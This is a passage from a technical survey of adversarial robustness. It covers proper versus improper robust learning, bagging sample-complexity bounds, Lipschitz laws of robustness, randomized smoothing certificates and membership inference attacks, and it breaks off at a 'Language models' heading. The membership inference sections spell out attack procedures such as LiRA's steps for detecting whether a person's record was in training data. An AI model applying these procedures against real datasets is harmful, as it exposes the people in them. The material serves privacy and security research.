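All these results concern particular distributions. For a guarantee that holds on every distribution, the natural learner to try is an idealised form of adversarial training, which chooses from a given class a classifier with the lowest robust error on the training sample. Without an attacker, choosing a classifier with the lowest ordinary training error is nearly optimal whenever the class has finite VC dimension v.

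*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that, with an attacker, this rule and every other *proper* learner can fail even when v = 1. A proper learner is one that must output a classifier from the class.

The construction starts with 3m inputs, spaced so widely that the attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same point. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier. It outputs 0 at m points, one within the attacker's reach of each chosen input, and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point. If every correct label is 1, each classifier can therefore be fooled on its m chosen inputs but not on the other 2m.

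This class has VC dimension at most 1 because no pair of points can get all four combinations of labels. Two points can both get the label 0 only if they are exceptional points of the same classifier, and then every classifier in the class gives them the same label.

Now suppose that test inputs come only from 2m of the 3m inputs, each equally likely and labelled 1. The classifier whose m chosen inputs are the ones that never occur has no robust errors. A proper learner with m examples has seen at most m of the inputs that occur, and it has no information about which unseen inputs occur. It must output a classifier that can be fooled on m of the 3m inputs. On average, at least m/2 of those m inputs do occur, so the classifier's expected robust error is at least 1/4. Since m can be any number, Montasser and colleagues could combine these classes into one class with v = 1 that no proper learner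 can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

A learner that may choose a classifier outside the original class can avoid all errors here by always answering 1. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class also works, because no altered input causes more than one of them to err.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds whenever v is finite. Their learner trains classifiers one after another, giving more weight to altered inputs that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by a vote. Up to logarithms, their bound on the number of examples is v·v*/γ, where v* is the *dual VC dimension*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest k for which some k classifiers in the class give all 2^k combinations of answers, each at some input. It never exceeds 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for v = 10. Some classes reach that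 value, so the bound was exponential in v in the worst case.

### Voting over random subsamples

Two papers removed the exponential factor in 2026 with a much simpler learner. It draws many random subsamples of the training data, runs idealised adversarial training on each, and outputs the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Statisticians have used this method, called *bagging*, since the 1990s.

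In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/γ examples are enough in the realizable case, where some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Bagging draws subsamples of the training data with replacement. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) obtained the same bound in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* by instead keeping each example with probability one half. They also proved a bound of order (v + log(1/δ))/γ² for the agnostic case, where Montasser's result has extra logarithmic factors.

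These are the same formulas as for ordinary learning. No learner can improve on them by more than a constant factor, because the theorems also cover an attacker who changes nothing. Neither formula includes r, d or the size of the perturbation sets. Montasser recounts that if the attacker can choose from at most k altered versions of each input, a single run of idealised adversarial training needs about v·log k/γ examples. The vote removes the log k factor, so it works even when k is infinite.

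Any single classifier may misclassify some point near almost every input, as in the construction above. Voting helps because the attacker must find one altered input that at least half of the classifiers misclassify.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the realizable case using only counting. They start with n examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. They leave out each example in turn, take the vote over all 2^(n−1) subsets of the others, and check whether the attacker can defeat this vote on the left-out example. The claim is that the number q of examples on which the attacker succeeds is at most 60v, however large n is. A new test example is statistically equivalent to a left-out one, so the expected robust error is at most 60v/n.

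For each of the q examples, fix an altered input z at which the vote is wrong. The vote is taken over the subsets that omit the example, which are half of all 2^n subsets. Since the vote is wrong at z, at least half of these subsets, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, produce a classifier that is wrong at z.

Averaged over all subsets, a trained classifier is therefore wrong at at least q/4 of the q altered inputs. If fewer than one subset in sixteen produced a classifier with at least q/5 errors, the average would be below q/4, even if those classifiers were wrong at all q inputs. So at least 2^n/16 subsets produce a classifier with at least q/5 errors.

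By *Sauer's lemma*, a class of VC dimension v can label q points in at most (eq/v)^v ways when q is at least v, where e is about 2.718. The 2^n/16 subsets therefore produce at most this many different patterns of errors, so some pattern with q/5 or more errors must come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/v)^v) different subsets.

But a classifier correctly labels every altered version of each example it was trained on. So a subset that produces this pattern must omit every example on which the pattern is wrong. If there are at least q/5 such examples, at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets omit them all.

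Combining the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. With v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. The same comparison shows that q must be less than 60v for every v.

The proof works because a classifier can err only on examples that its subset omitted. The omissions are random, and a class with a small VC dimension cannot produce enough different error patterns to match them.

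With v = 10 and 100,000 examples, the expected robust error is at most 0.6%. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, not just on average, the learner computes the vote on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, then takes a majority over these votes. In the agnostic case, a cutoff of one half is too crude, so the learner chooses the cutoff using held-out examples.

### The number of training runs

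The vote in the proof runs over all 2^n subsets, which is too many to compute for a realistic n. Montasser proved that, for his version of the learner, a random selection of order v* + log(1/δ) subsamples is enough. The dual VC dimension v* therefore no longer affects how many examples the learner needs, only how many times it has to train.

A learner that can use adversarial training only as a black box, submitting a dataset and getting back a classifier, cannot avoid this requirement. For every v, Montasser constructed classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner can fail if it trains fewer than v* times. Its robust error then exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has.

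The proof splits the returned classifiers into two groups. If there are fewer than v* classifiers, the class provides two inputs such that every classifier in one group answers 0 on both and every classifier in the other group answers 1 on both. The correct labels of the two inputs differ, however. The learner knows that one label is 0 and the other is 1 but has almost no information about which is which, and no way of combining the classifiers can supply it.

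Montasser cites for comparison a recent result that, without an attacker, a majority vote over three training runs gives an optimal learner. Robust learning takes at least 2,047 runs in the worst case with v = 10. Many natural classes need far fewer because their dual VC dimension is smaller. It is about v for halfspaces (linear classifiers) and at most a power of v for some neural networks. The runs are also independent and can take place in parallel, whereas the 2019 learner had to train in sequence and needed on the order of n^v runs.

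### Why the Gaussian gap is consistent with the 2026 theorems

In the Gaussian example with a million coordinates, the averaging learner needed one training example without an attacker and 100 with an attacker at r = 0.5. The 2026 theorems show that the robust and ordinary sample complexities are within a constant factor of each other. These results are compatible because the theorems concern the hardest distribution for the class, while the Gaussian distribution is an easy one.

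Halfspaces on d coordinates have VC dimension v = d + 1. For d = 1,000,000 and a target error of 1%, the distribution-free formula gives on the order of 100 million examples, with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian classes, a learner needs one example without an attacker and on the order of √d with one, which is still far fewer than the order d that ordinary learning needs on the hardest distributions.

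Some pairs of class and attacker also require far fewer examples than the formula suggests. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro give an example in which the class contains every possible classifier, so v is infinite, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can then be right under attack, and in the realizable case one example is enough to determine that answer. Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding the exact number of examples needed for each pair of class and attacker as an open problem.

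For large neural networks, v usually exceeds the number of training examples, so the theorems give no useful bound on the robust error. They do suggest an experiment, and Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote over adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would narrow the gap between training and test accuracy seen on CIFAR-10.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

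Robustness depends on the size of the model as well as the size of the sample. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. If a classifier predicts the sign of a function, and the function equals 1 at some input, an attacker has to move that input by at least 1/L to change the prediction. Fitting the training data with a function that has a small L is therefore one way to make the classifier robust on that data.

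Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy labels closely and also keep a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level, so that it partly fits the noise itself. If the inputs have length about 1, the model's Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithms. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as n and d grow takes about nd, or d times as many.

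The proof starts with a single function and random labels of +1 or −1. On a high-dimensional Gaussian or sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average at almost every input, a property called *isoperimetry*. That average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so for one of the two labels the function's chance of fitting an example is at most about e^(−d/L²). Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A set of N such functions is likely to contain one that fits only if ln N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters of bounded size behaves like a finite set with ln N of about p, so p must be at least about nd/L², which is the law.

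About nd parameters are also enough. In high dimensions, random inputs lie far apart, so a function can fit the data with a separate smooth bump at each of the n training inputs. Each bump takes d parameters for its position and one for its height.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They took d to be the number of directions in which the images really vary, somewhere between 15 and 150, rather than the number of pixels. With d in that range, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative. The law concerns the fit to noisy training labels, while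 the experiments measured accuracy on new images, and the law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

The original proof requires bounded weights, and with three or more layers the law is false without this condition. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. A network with m hidden units that fits n examples has L of at least order √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly one unit per example. The theorem covers units whose response consists of straight pieces, including ReLU. Each unit creates kinks along flat surfaces, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with a small L can therefore have only gentle kinks, however large the weights are.

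Other work has changed the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) allows any bounded distribution, but its bound for general models is only of order √(n/p), without the factor d. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian. The original law holds for them as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger models the guarantee is weaker, and about n√d parameters may be enough for a constant L. Peter shows that this weaker bound is the correct one for some distributions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the law also extends beyond squared error to common classification losses.

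None of these results implies that a large model is automatically robust. In an analysis Peter cites, *random features* models, which train only their last layer, stay vulnerable at every size.

### When computation is the obstacle

The 2026 learners require exact minimisation of the robust error on a sample. If there is an efficient way to do this and v* is small, Montasser's theorem converts it into an efficient robust learner. But not every problem has such a method, and robust learning can be computationally infeasible even when the sample contains all the information a learner needs.

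Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 result of this kind by Bubeck and co-authors, who used the *statistical query* model. In this model, a learner chooses averages over the distribution, such as how often an input has a certain property and the label 1, and receives approximate values for them instead of individual examples. Many practical training methods, including those that follow the average slope of a loss, can work this way.

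Bubeck and co-authors constructed a classification problem in d dimensions for which a statistical-query learner needs a number of queries that grows only as a power of d to find an ordinary classifier, but exponentially many to find a robust one. A modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but the learner cannot find it in a reasonable time.

Chen and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Garg and co-authors, who found learning tasks in which robustness is possible only against attackers with limited computing power.

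## Certifying a prediction by adding random noise to the input

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input alters the classifier's answer. Robust error is an average over inputs, so a low value does not show which predictions are safe, and a failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe either. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a measured robust accuracy of 60% already allows for many failures.

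Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount that certifying a network exactly from its weights is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by building a new classifier around the network. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with the original network (the *base classifier*) and returns the most common label. The first guarantees for this method, one of which used inequalities from differential privacy, were too cautious. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee.

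### The guarantee and its proof

Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose the base classifier assigns the label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p > 1/2. The smoothed classifier then outputs A at x and at every input closer to x than σΦ⁻¹(p) in Euclidean distance. This holds for any base classifier.

To prove it, suppose an attacker adds δ to x. The noisy copies now follow a normal distribution centred at x + δ instead of x. We need the lowest probability that A can have under the new distribution, given that it had probability p under the old one.

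The base classifier defines a test that answers "shifted" whenever its label is not A. The test's false-positive rate is 1 − p, and its true-positive rate is the probability that the label is not A after the attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test has the highest true-positive rate for a given false-positive rate. The worst-case base classifier therefore answers A exactly where the likelihood ratio is below a cutoff. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the ratio depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, so the worst-case classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

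The attack shifts the distribution by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. The lowest possible probability of A is the trade-off function for this shift, evaluated at a false-positive rate of 1 − p. This probability equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 1.16. A still gets at least 91% of the votes on average after a change of length 0.5, and at least 63% after a change of length 1.

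The bound is tight because the worst-case linear classifier is consistent with p, and a perturbation just larger than the radius can change its smoothed prediction. A method that uses only p cannot rule this classifier out, so it cannot certify a larger radius. A real network may resist larger perturbations, but proving that requires more information about the network.

Brau and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of the Lipschitz constant. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a label gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any base classifier.

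### The number of noisy copies

For a neural network, p must be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of the input to choose a label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit on that label's probability. The procedure returns the label and a radius if the limit is above one half, and abstains otherwise.

When all n copies agree, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted probability of issuing a false certificate. The table uses σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

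| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

These are the best possible results for each number of copies. If one copy in a hundred disagrees, 100,000 copies certify a radius of only about 1.1. Larger radii quickly become impractical, since a radius of 2.5 takes about 24 million copies even if they all agree.

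Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of a standard test would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an input to a point where the leading label has barely half the votes.

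Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. But when all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number lowers this chance to one in a million at the same radius. Their other objection, that each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network, is harder to answer.

### Accuracy lost to noise

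A larger σ gives larger radii for the same p, but it also hides more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy without an attack was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The *certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. With the best σ for each radius, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

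Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images because it has to recognise them. A later variant, described in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then applies an off-the-shelf classifier. The guarantee still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves the certificates by making the classifier robust to the distortions that the denoiser introduces.

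*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second network to set σ for each input. The proof still holds if σ is constant around each input. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1 by 16% to 20% over earlier methods with variable noise. Prediction took 60% more computation than with a single noise level.

### The limit in high dimensions

An attacker who may change each of the d coordinates by up to r can make a change of length r√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, changes of up to 8/255 per value can have a total length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 agreeing copies certify a radius of only 1.23, and certifying 1.74 would take about 27,000.

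For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change per value has length 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same prediction, the certified radius is only 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2 to cover this change. That is more than three times the difference between black and white. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels, for instance, would reduce σ from 3.2 to 0.46, but would leave only 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

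Three papers in 2020 showed that changing the type of noise does not remove this limit. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues) considered a broad class of noise that is drawn independently for each coordinate from the same distribution. The largest change per coordinate that such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues) allowed any noise distribution that protects every base classifier. It proved that, for a fixed gap between the scores of the top two labels, the noise in 99% of the pixels must have a typical size of at least order r√d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually drowns out the image as d grows.

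*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved the most general result, which allows the noise distribution to vary from input to input. The result requires smoothing to preserve enough information that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives noticeably different votes. Under this condition, smoothing can certify changes of at most order 1/√d per coordinate, and Gaussian noise achieves this up to a constant factor.

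The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to distributions, with total variation as the distance between distributions. For an attacker limited per coordinate, changing one coordinate by 1 counts the same as changing all d coordinates by 1. But if every single-coordinate change visibly affects the distribution, the effect of changing many coordinates together, measured in total variation, typically grows like √d. The permitted change per coordinate must shrink by the same factor to keep the combined effect small.

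Yang and colleagues call their condition very mild, but it requires that smoothing preserve a difference in a single pixel. Real classes usually differ in many pixels, so the theorem does not rule out classifiers that discard fine detail, as in the averaging example. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier than p alone, although one algorithm that does so is 100 times slower.

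Different noise does help against some other attackers. When the attacker's limit is on the total size of the changes across all coordinates, uniform noise works better than the Laplace noise used earlier. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 14% to 25% for a total change of 4.

### Text and images together

Some systems take both text and images, and an attacker may alter both. A safety filter for such a system has to catch a caption and a picture that are harmless separately but hateful together. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't rule out an attack that changes both. Suppose word changes alone can lower the probability of the verdict "unsafe" from 90% to 60%, and pixel changes alone can do the same. Neither attack reverses a majority vote, but both together might.

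Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for text and images in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They randomly change the words and independently add Gaussian noise to the image, so the overall likelihood ratio is the product of the text and image ratios. The worst-case classifier compares this product with one cutoff, so separate cutoffs for text and image cannot describe it.

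With text alone, many noisy versions can share the same likelihood ratio, so there may be no cutoff that gives exactly the observed p. The image noise spreads these ratios out continuously, so exactly one such cutoff always exists, and a simple numerical search finds it. The procedure then takes the worst result over all permitted word changes. It was tested on memes that are hateful only as a combination of text and image. A comparison method that randomly subsamples the text and the image separately could not certify any of them.

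### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average over inputs. A rule that needs little computation decides whether to approve a prediction, for instance by checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a cutoff. They choose the cutoff using a set of unlabelled images for which they can compute full certificates. They guarantee that the probability, averaged over inputs, of the rule approving an input whose label an attacker has changed is at most α.

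An attacker may alter the input before the rule is applied, and one version of the method accounts for this with the smoothing bound. With σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.14 can raise an error rate of 2.7% to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.027) + 0.28), or 5%. Keeping the error rate on unaltered images below 2.7% therefore guarantees a rate of at most 5% under such an attack.

On ImageNet at this radius, smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies certified 70% of images. The faster rule approved 56% using a single pass, plus 50 passes to choose the label. Applying full smoothing only to the images that the rule rejected raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per image. This saves computation but weakens the guarantee, since the errors may be concentrated in one class or one group of users. In a related approach, *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes of the noisy copies and calibrates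 its radii statistically.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The main alternative to smoothing is a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. If its highest score exceeds the next highest by m, no change to the input shorter than m/√2 can alter the prediction. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and a certificate that has no random error. Hu and colleagues built such networks with up to 2 billion parameters, using matrices that preserve distances, and reported the highest certified accuracies so far for this approach.

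| Images | Certified Euclidean radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing is still more accurate on ImageNet. In experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues, it reached a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.14. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to reach 37% at radius 1 on a sample of 500 images.

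A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and co-authors found in the reference code for one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although a large share of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same label would get a certificate for every input. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified the predictions for 70% of images, but only 56% of images had predictions that were both certified and correct, so about one certificate in five was for a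 wrong label.

Adversarial examples can receive certificates too. If an attacker moves an image by a distance of 3, well into the region of another class, the system may certify the wrong label with a radius of 1.2. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that a certificate with this radius is still useful if the attacker cannot move an input further than 1.2, because the original image then lies within the certified radius and the attack cannot have changed its predicted label. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a defender can know the attacker's limit.

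A small rotation may change many pixels by large amounts while leaving the picture recognisable, and a Euclidean certificate is unlikely to cover it. Certificates for test inputs also don't cover corrupted training data, which needs separate certificates. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use the certified radii to rule out places where adversarial examples cannot be, which makes them easier to find. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

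They agree with the objection that a partial guarantee is still better than none, but expect that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They also consider the objection that certificates are meant for technical users at this stage. They answer that other people will come to rely on certificates as the systems spread, and need a clear account of what the certificates cover.

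## Testing whether a record was in the training data

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which limits what an attacker can do to a prediction in randomized smoothing, also gives the best possible test for membership inference, where the attacker tries to determine whether a system used a certain record. The power of the test depends on how far one record shifts the distribution of the output. The attacker can find this shift with a short calculation for a published average, but has to measure it by experiment for a trained network.

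### Published averages

Suppose a study publishes the average x̄ of n records. Each record has d independent attributes, scaled so that each has variance 1 in the population. The attacker knows the population mean p and one person's record y, and computes the score

T = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)(x̄ⱼ − pⱼ),

where the sum runs over the d attributes. The score is high if the study's average deviates from the population in the same directions as the person does.

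If the person was not in the study, y and x̄ are independent. Each term then has mean 0 and variance 1/n, so T has mean 0 and standard deviation √(d/n). If the person was in the study, their record makes up 1/n of the average, which adds (yⱼ − pⱼ)²/n to each term. This raises the mean of T to d/n but barely changes its spread when n is large. The means for members and non-members are therefore about √(d/n) standard deviations apart.

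When d is large, T is approximately normal, and the attacker must distinguish N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), as in the first section, with μ = √(d/n). If the attributes are normally distributed, no other test does noticeably better, because T differs from the log-likelihood ratio by little more than a constant that depends on y.

| Attributes published about 1,000 people | Separation √(d/n) | True positives at 1% false positives |
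|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 9,000 | 3 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 10 | almost 100% |

In the last row, a cutoff halfway between the two means makes both error rates about 3 in 10 million. One person shifts each average by only about 1/√n of its sampling noise, far too little to notice in any single attribute, but the attacker adds up the shifts across all d attributes.

Unusual people are easier to detect. For a particular record y, the separation is ‖y − p‖/√n, where p is the population mean. This equals √(d/n) for a record at the typical distance of √d from the mean. When d = n, tripling that distance raises the separation from 1 to 3 and the true-positive rate from 9% to 75%.

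In the best-known early attack of this kind, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether a given person had contributed to a mixture of many people's DNA. They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each SNP they measured how much closer the person was to the mixture than to a reference population, and they added up the results. In simulations, 25,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone who supplied just under 1% of the DNA, with a p-value below one in a million. According to the formula for T, only about 2,300 independent attributes would be enough. Real SNPs are correlated and the simulated measurements were noisy, which probably explains much of the difference.

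In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor without a false alarm. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, whose scores fell about halfway between those of members and non-members. The formula predicts these intermediate scores because a parent and child share half of their genetic variation.

Medical researchers had been publishing SNP frequencies for groups of patients, believing that averages hide individuals. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust restricted access to these statistics in response to tests that could detect whether a person was in the group (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015, *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*). To help researchers decide how many SNPs they could safely publish, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009) analysed the power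 of such tests in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*.

An attacker who does not know the population mean can estimate it from m reference people, which divides the separation by about √(1 + n/m). If the reference group is as large as the study, the separation shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. With a single reference person it falls to about √d/n, so the attack needs on the order of n² attributes. Dwork and colleagues showed that with slightly more attributes than this, an attack works even if the published averages are distorted by a small constant amount, though it is only guaranteed to find at least one member.

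### The likelihood-ratio attack on trained models

A trained network depends on its data in a far more complicated way than an average does, and no formula gives the effect of one record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) estimated this effect by training their own models to imitate the target. Because they knew which records these models had been trained on, they could then train another network to recognise from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. They tested the attack on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records.

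A simpler attack declares a record a member if its loss, the quantity that training minimises, is below a single cutoff. Both attacks treat all records alike. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, which runs a separate test for each record.

The ideal test would compare the probability of obtaining this exact network with and without the record, but nobody can compute these probabilities. LiRA reduces the network to one number, the confidence c that it assigns to the record's correct label, written as log(c/(1 − c)). On this scale, confidences are roughly normally distributed across training runs. The attack has four steps:

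1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large dataset, so that every record is in the training data of half the models.
2. For the record in question, fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with it and another to the scores of the models trained without it.
3. Compute the score of the model under attack.
4. Divide the density of that score under the "with" distribution by its density under the "without" distribution, and report a member if the ratio exceeds a cutoff.

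Suppose models trained without a certain unusual photograph give it scores around 0 (a confidence of 50%), and models trained with it give scores around 4 (98%), with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the model under attack gives it a score of 4, the likelihood ratio is e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1 in favour of membership. Suppose also that an easy photograph gets scores around 6 from models trained without it and 6.5 from models trained with it, with the same standard deviation. If the model under attack gives it a score of 6, the ratio is 0.88, very slight evidence against membership. Yet the model is more confident about the easy photograph, so an attack with a single loss cutoff would be more likely to classify that one as a member.

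Carlini and colleagues compared attacks on image classifiers, using 256 reference models for LiRA. The last two columns give the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members detected, CIFAR-10 | Members detected, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss cutoff for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Network trained to recognise members | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
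| Separate loss cutoff for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the damage an attack can do. The attack with a separate cutoff for each record has the lowest accuracy in the table but detects many more members than the two above it. The single loss cutoff reaches 59% accuracy by recognising non-members. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, as it predicted, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members.

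False positives matter even more when members are rare. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, a test that detects every member and has a 1% false-positive rate raises about ten false alarms for each member it finds.

Most of the computation in LiRA goes into training the reference models, which takes about six minutes per model for CIFAR-10. An attacker who cannot train new models for every record can instead use only models trained without the record, and test whether the observed score is unusually high compared with the scores those models give. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version detected at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

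Overfitting makes the attack easier. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, a ratio a developer can compute without running an attack. However, in experiments by Carlini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 models had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy than ImageNet models, yet leaked more at very low false-positive rates.

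### Newer test statistics

Recent attacks try to extract more information from fewer reference models. RMIA can work with only one or two. It compares the target record with other records from the population. For each record, it divides the model's probability by the average probability that the reference models give it. It then counts how many of the other records have a ratio below the target's by a set margin. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) replaces the count with an average of logarithms, so that larger differences contribute more.

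In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that training on a record usually raises models' confidence on it and makes that confidence vary less from model to model. LiRA's fitted normal distributions capture this smaller spread, but RMIA's ratio does not. Their attack combines LiRA's ratio with comparisons to other records, and they report that it detects over 25% more members than strong earlier attacks when false positives must be rare.

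For text, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, derived the best statistic for a model that reproduces its training data perfectly. Such a model gives a text x the probability k/N if x occurs k times among N training texts. Let q be the probability of x in human writing generally. The likelihood ratio compares the chance of k occurrences when one of the N texts is certain to be x with the chance when all N are random draws. It equals k/(Nq), which is the model's probability for the text divided by its true probability. The same ratio is the best test of whether the model wrote the text, and in their experiments a tool for detecting machine-written text was the strongest membership attack. Real language models are far from reproducing their training data perfectly, because they are usually trained on most texts only once.

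### Language models

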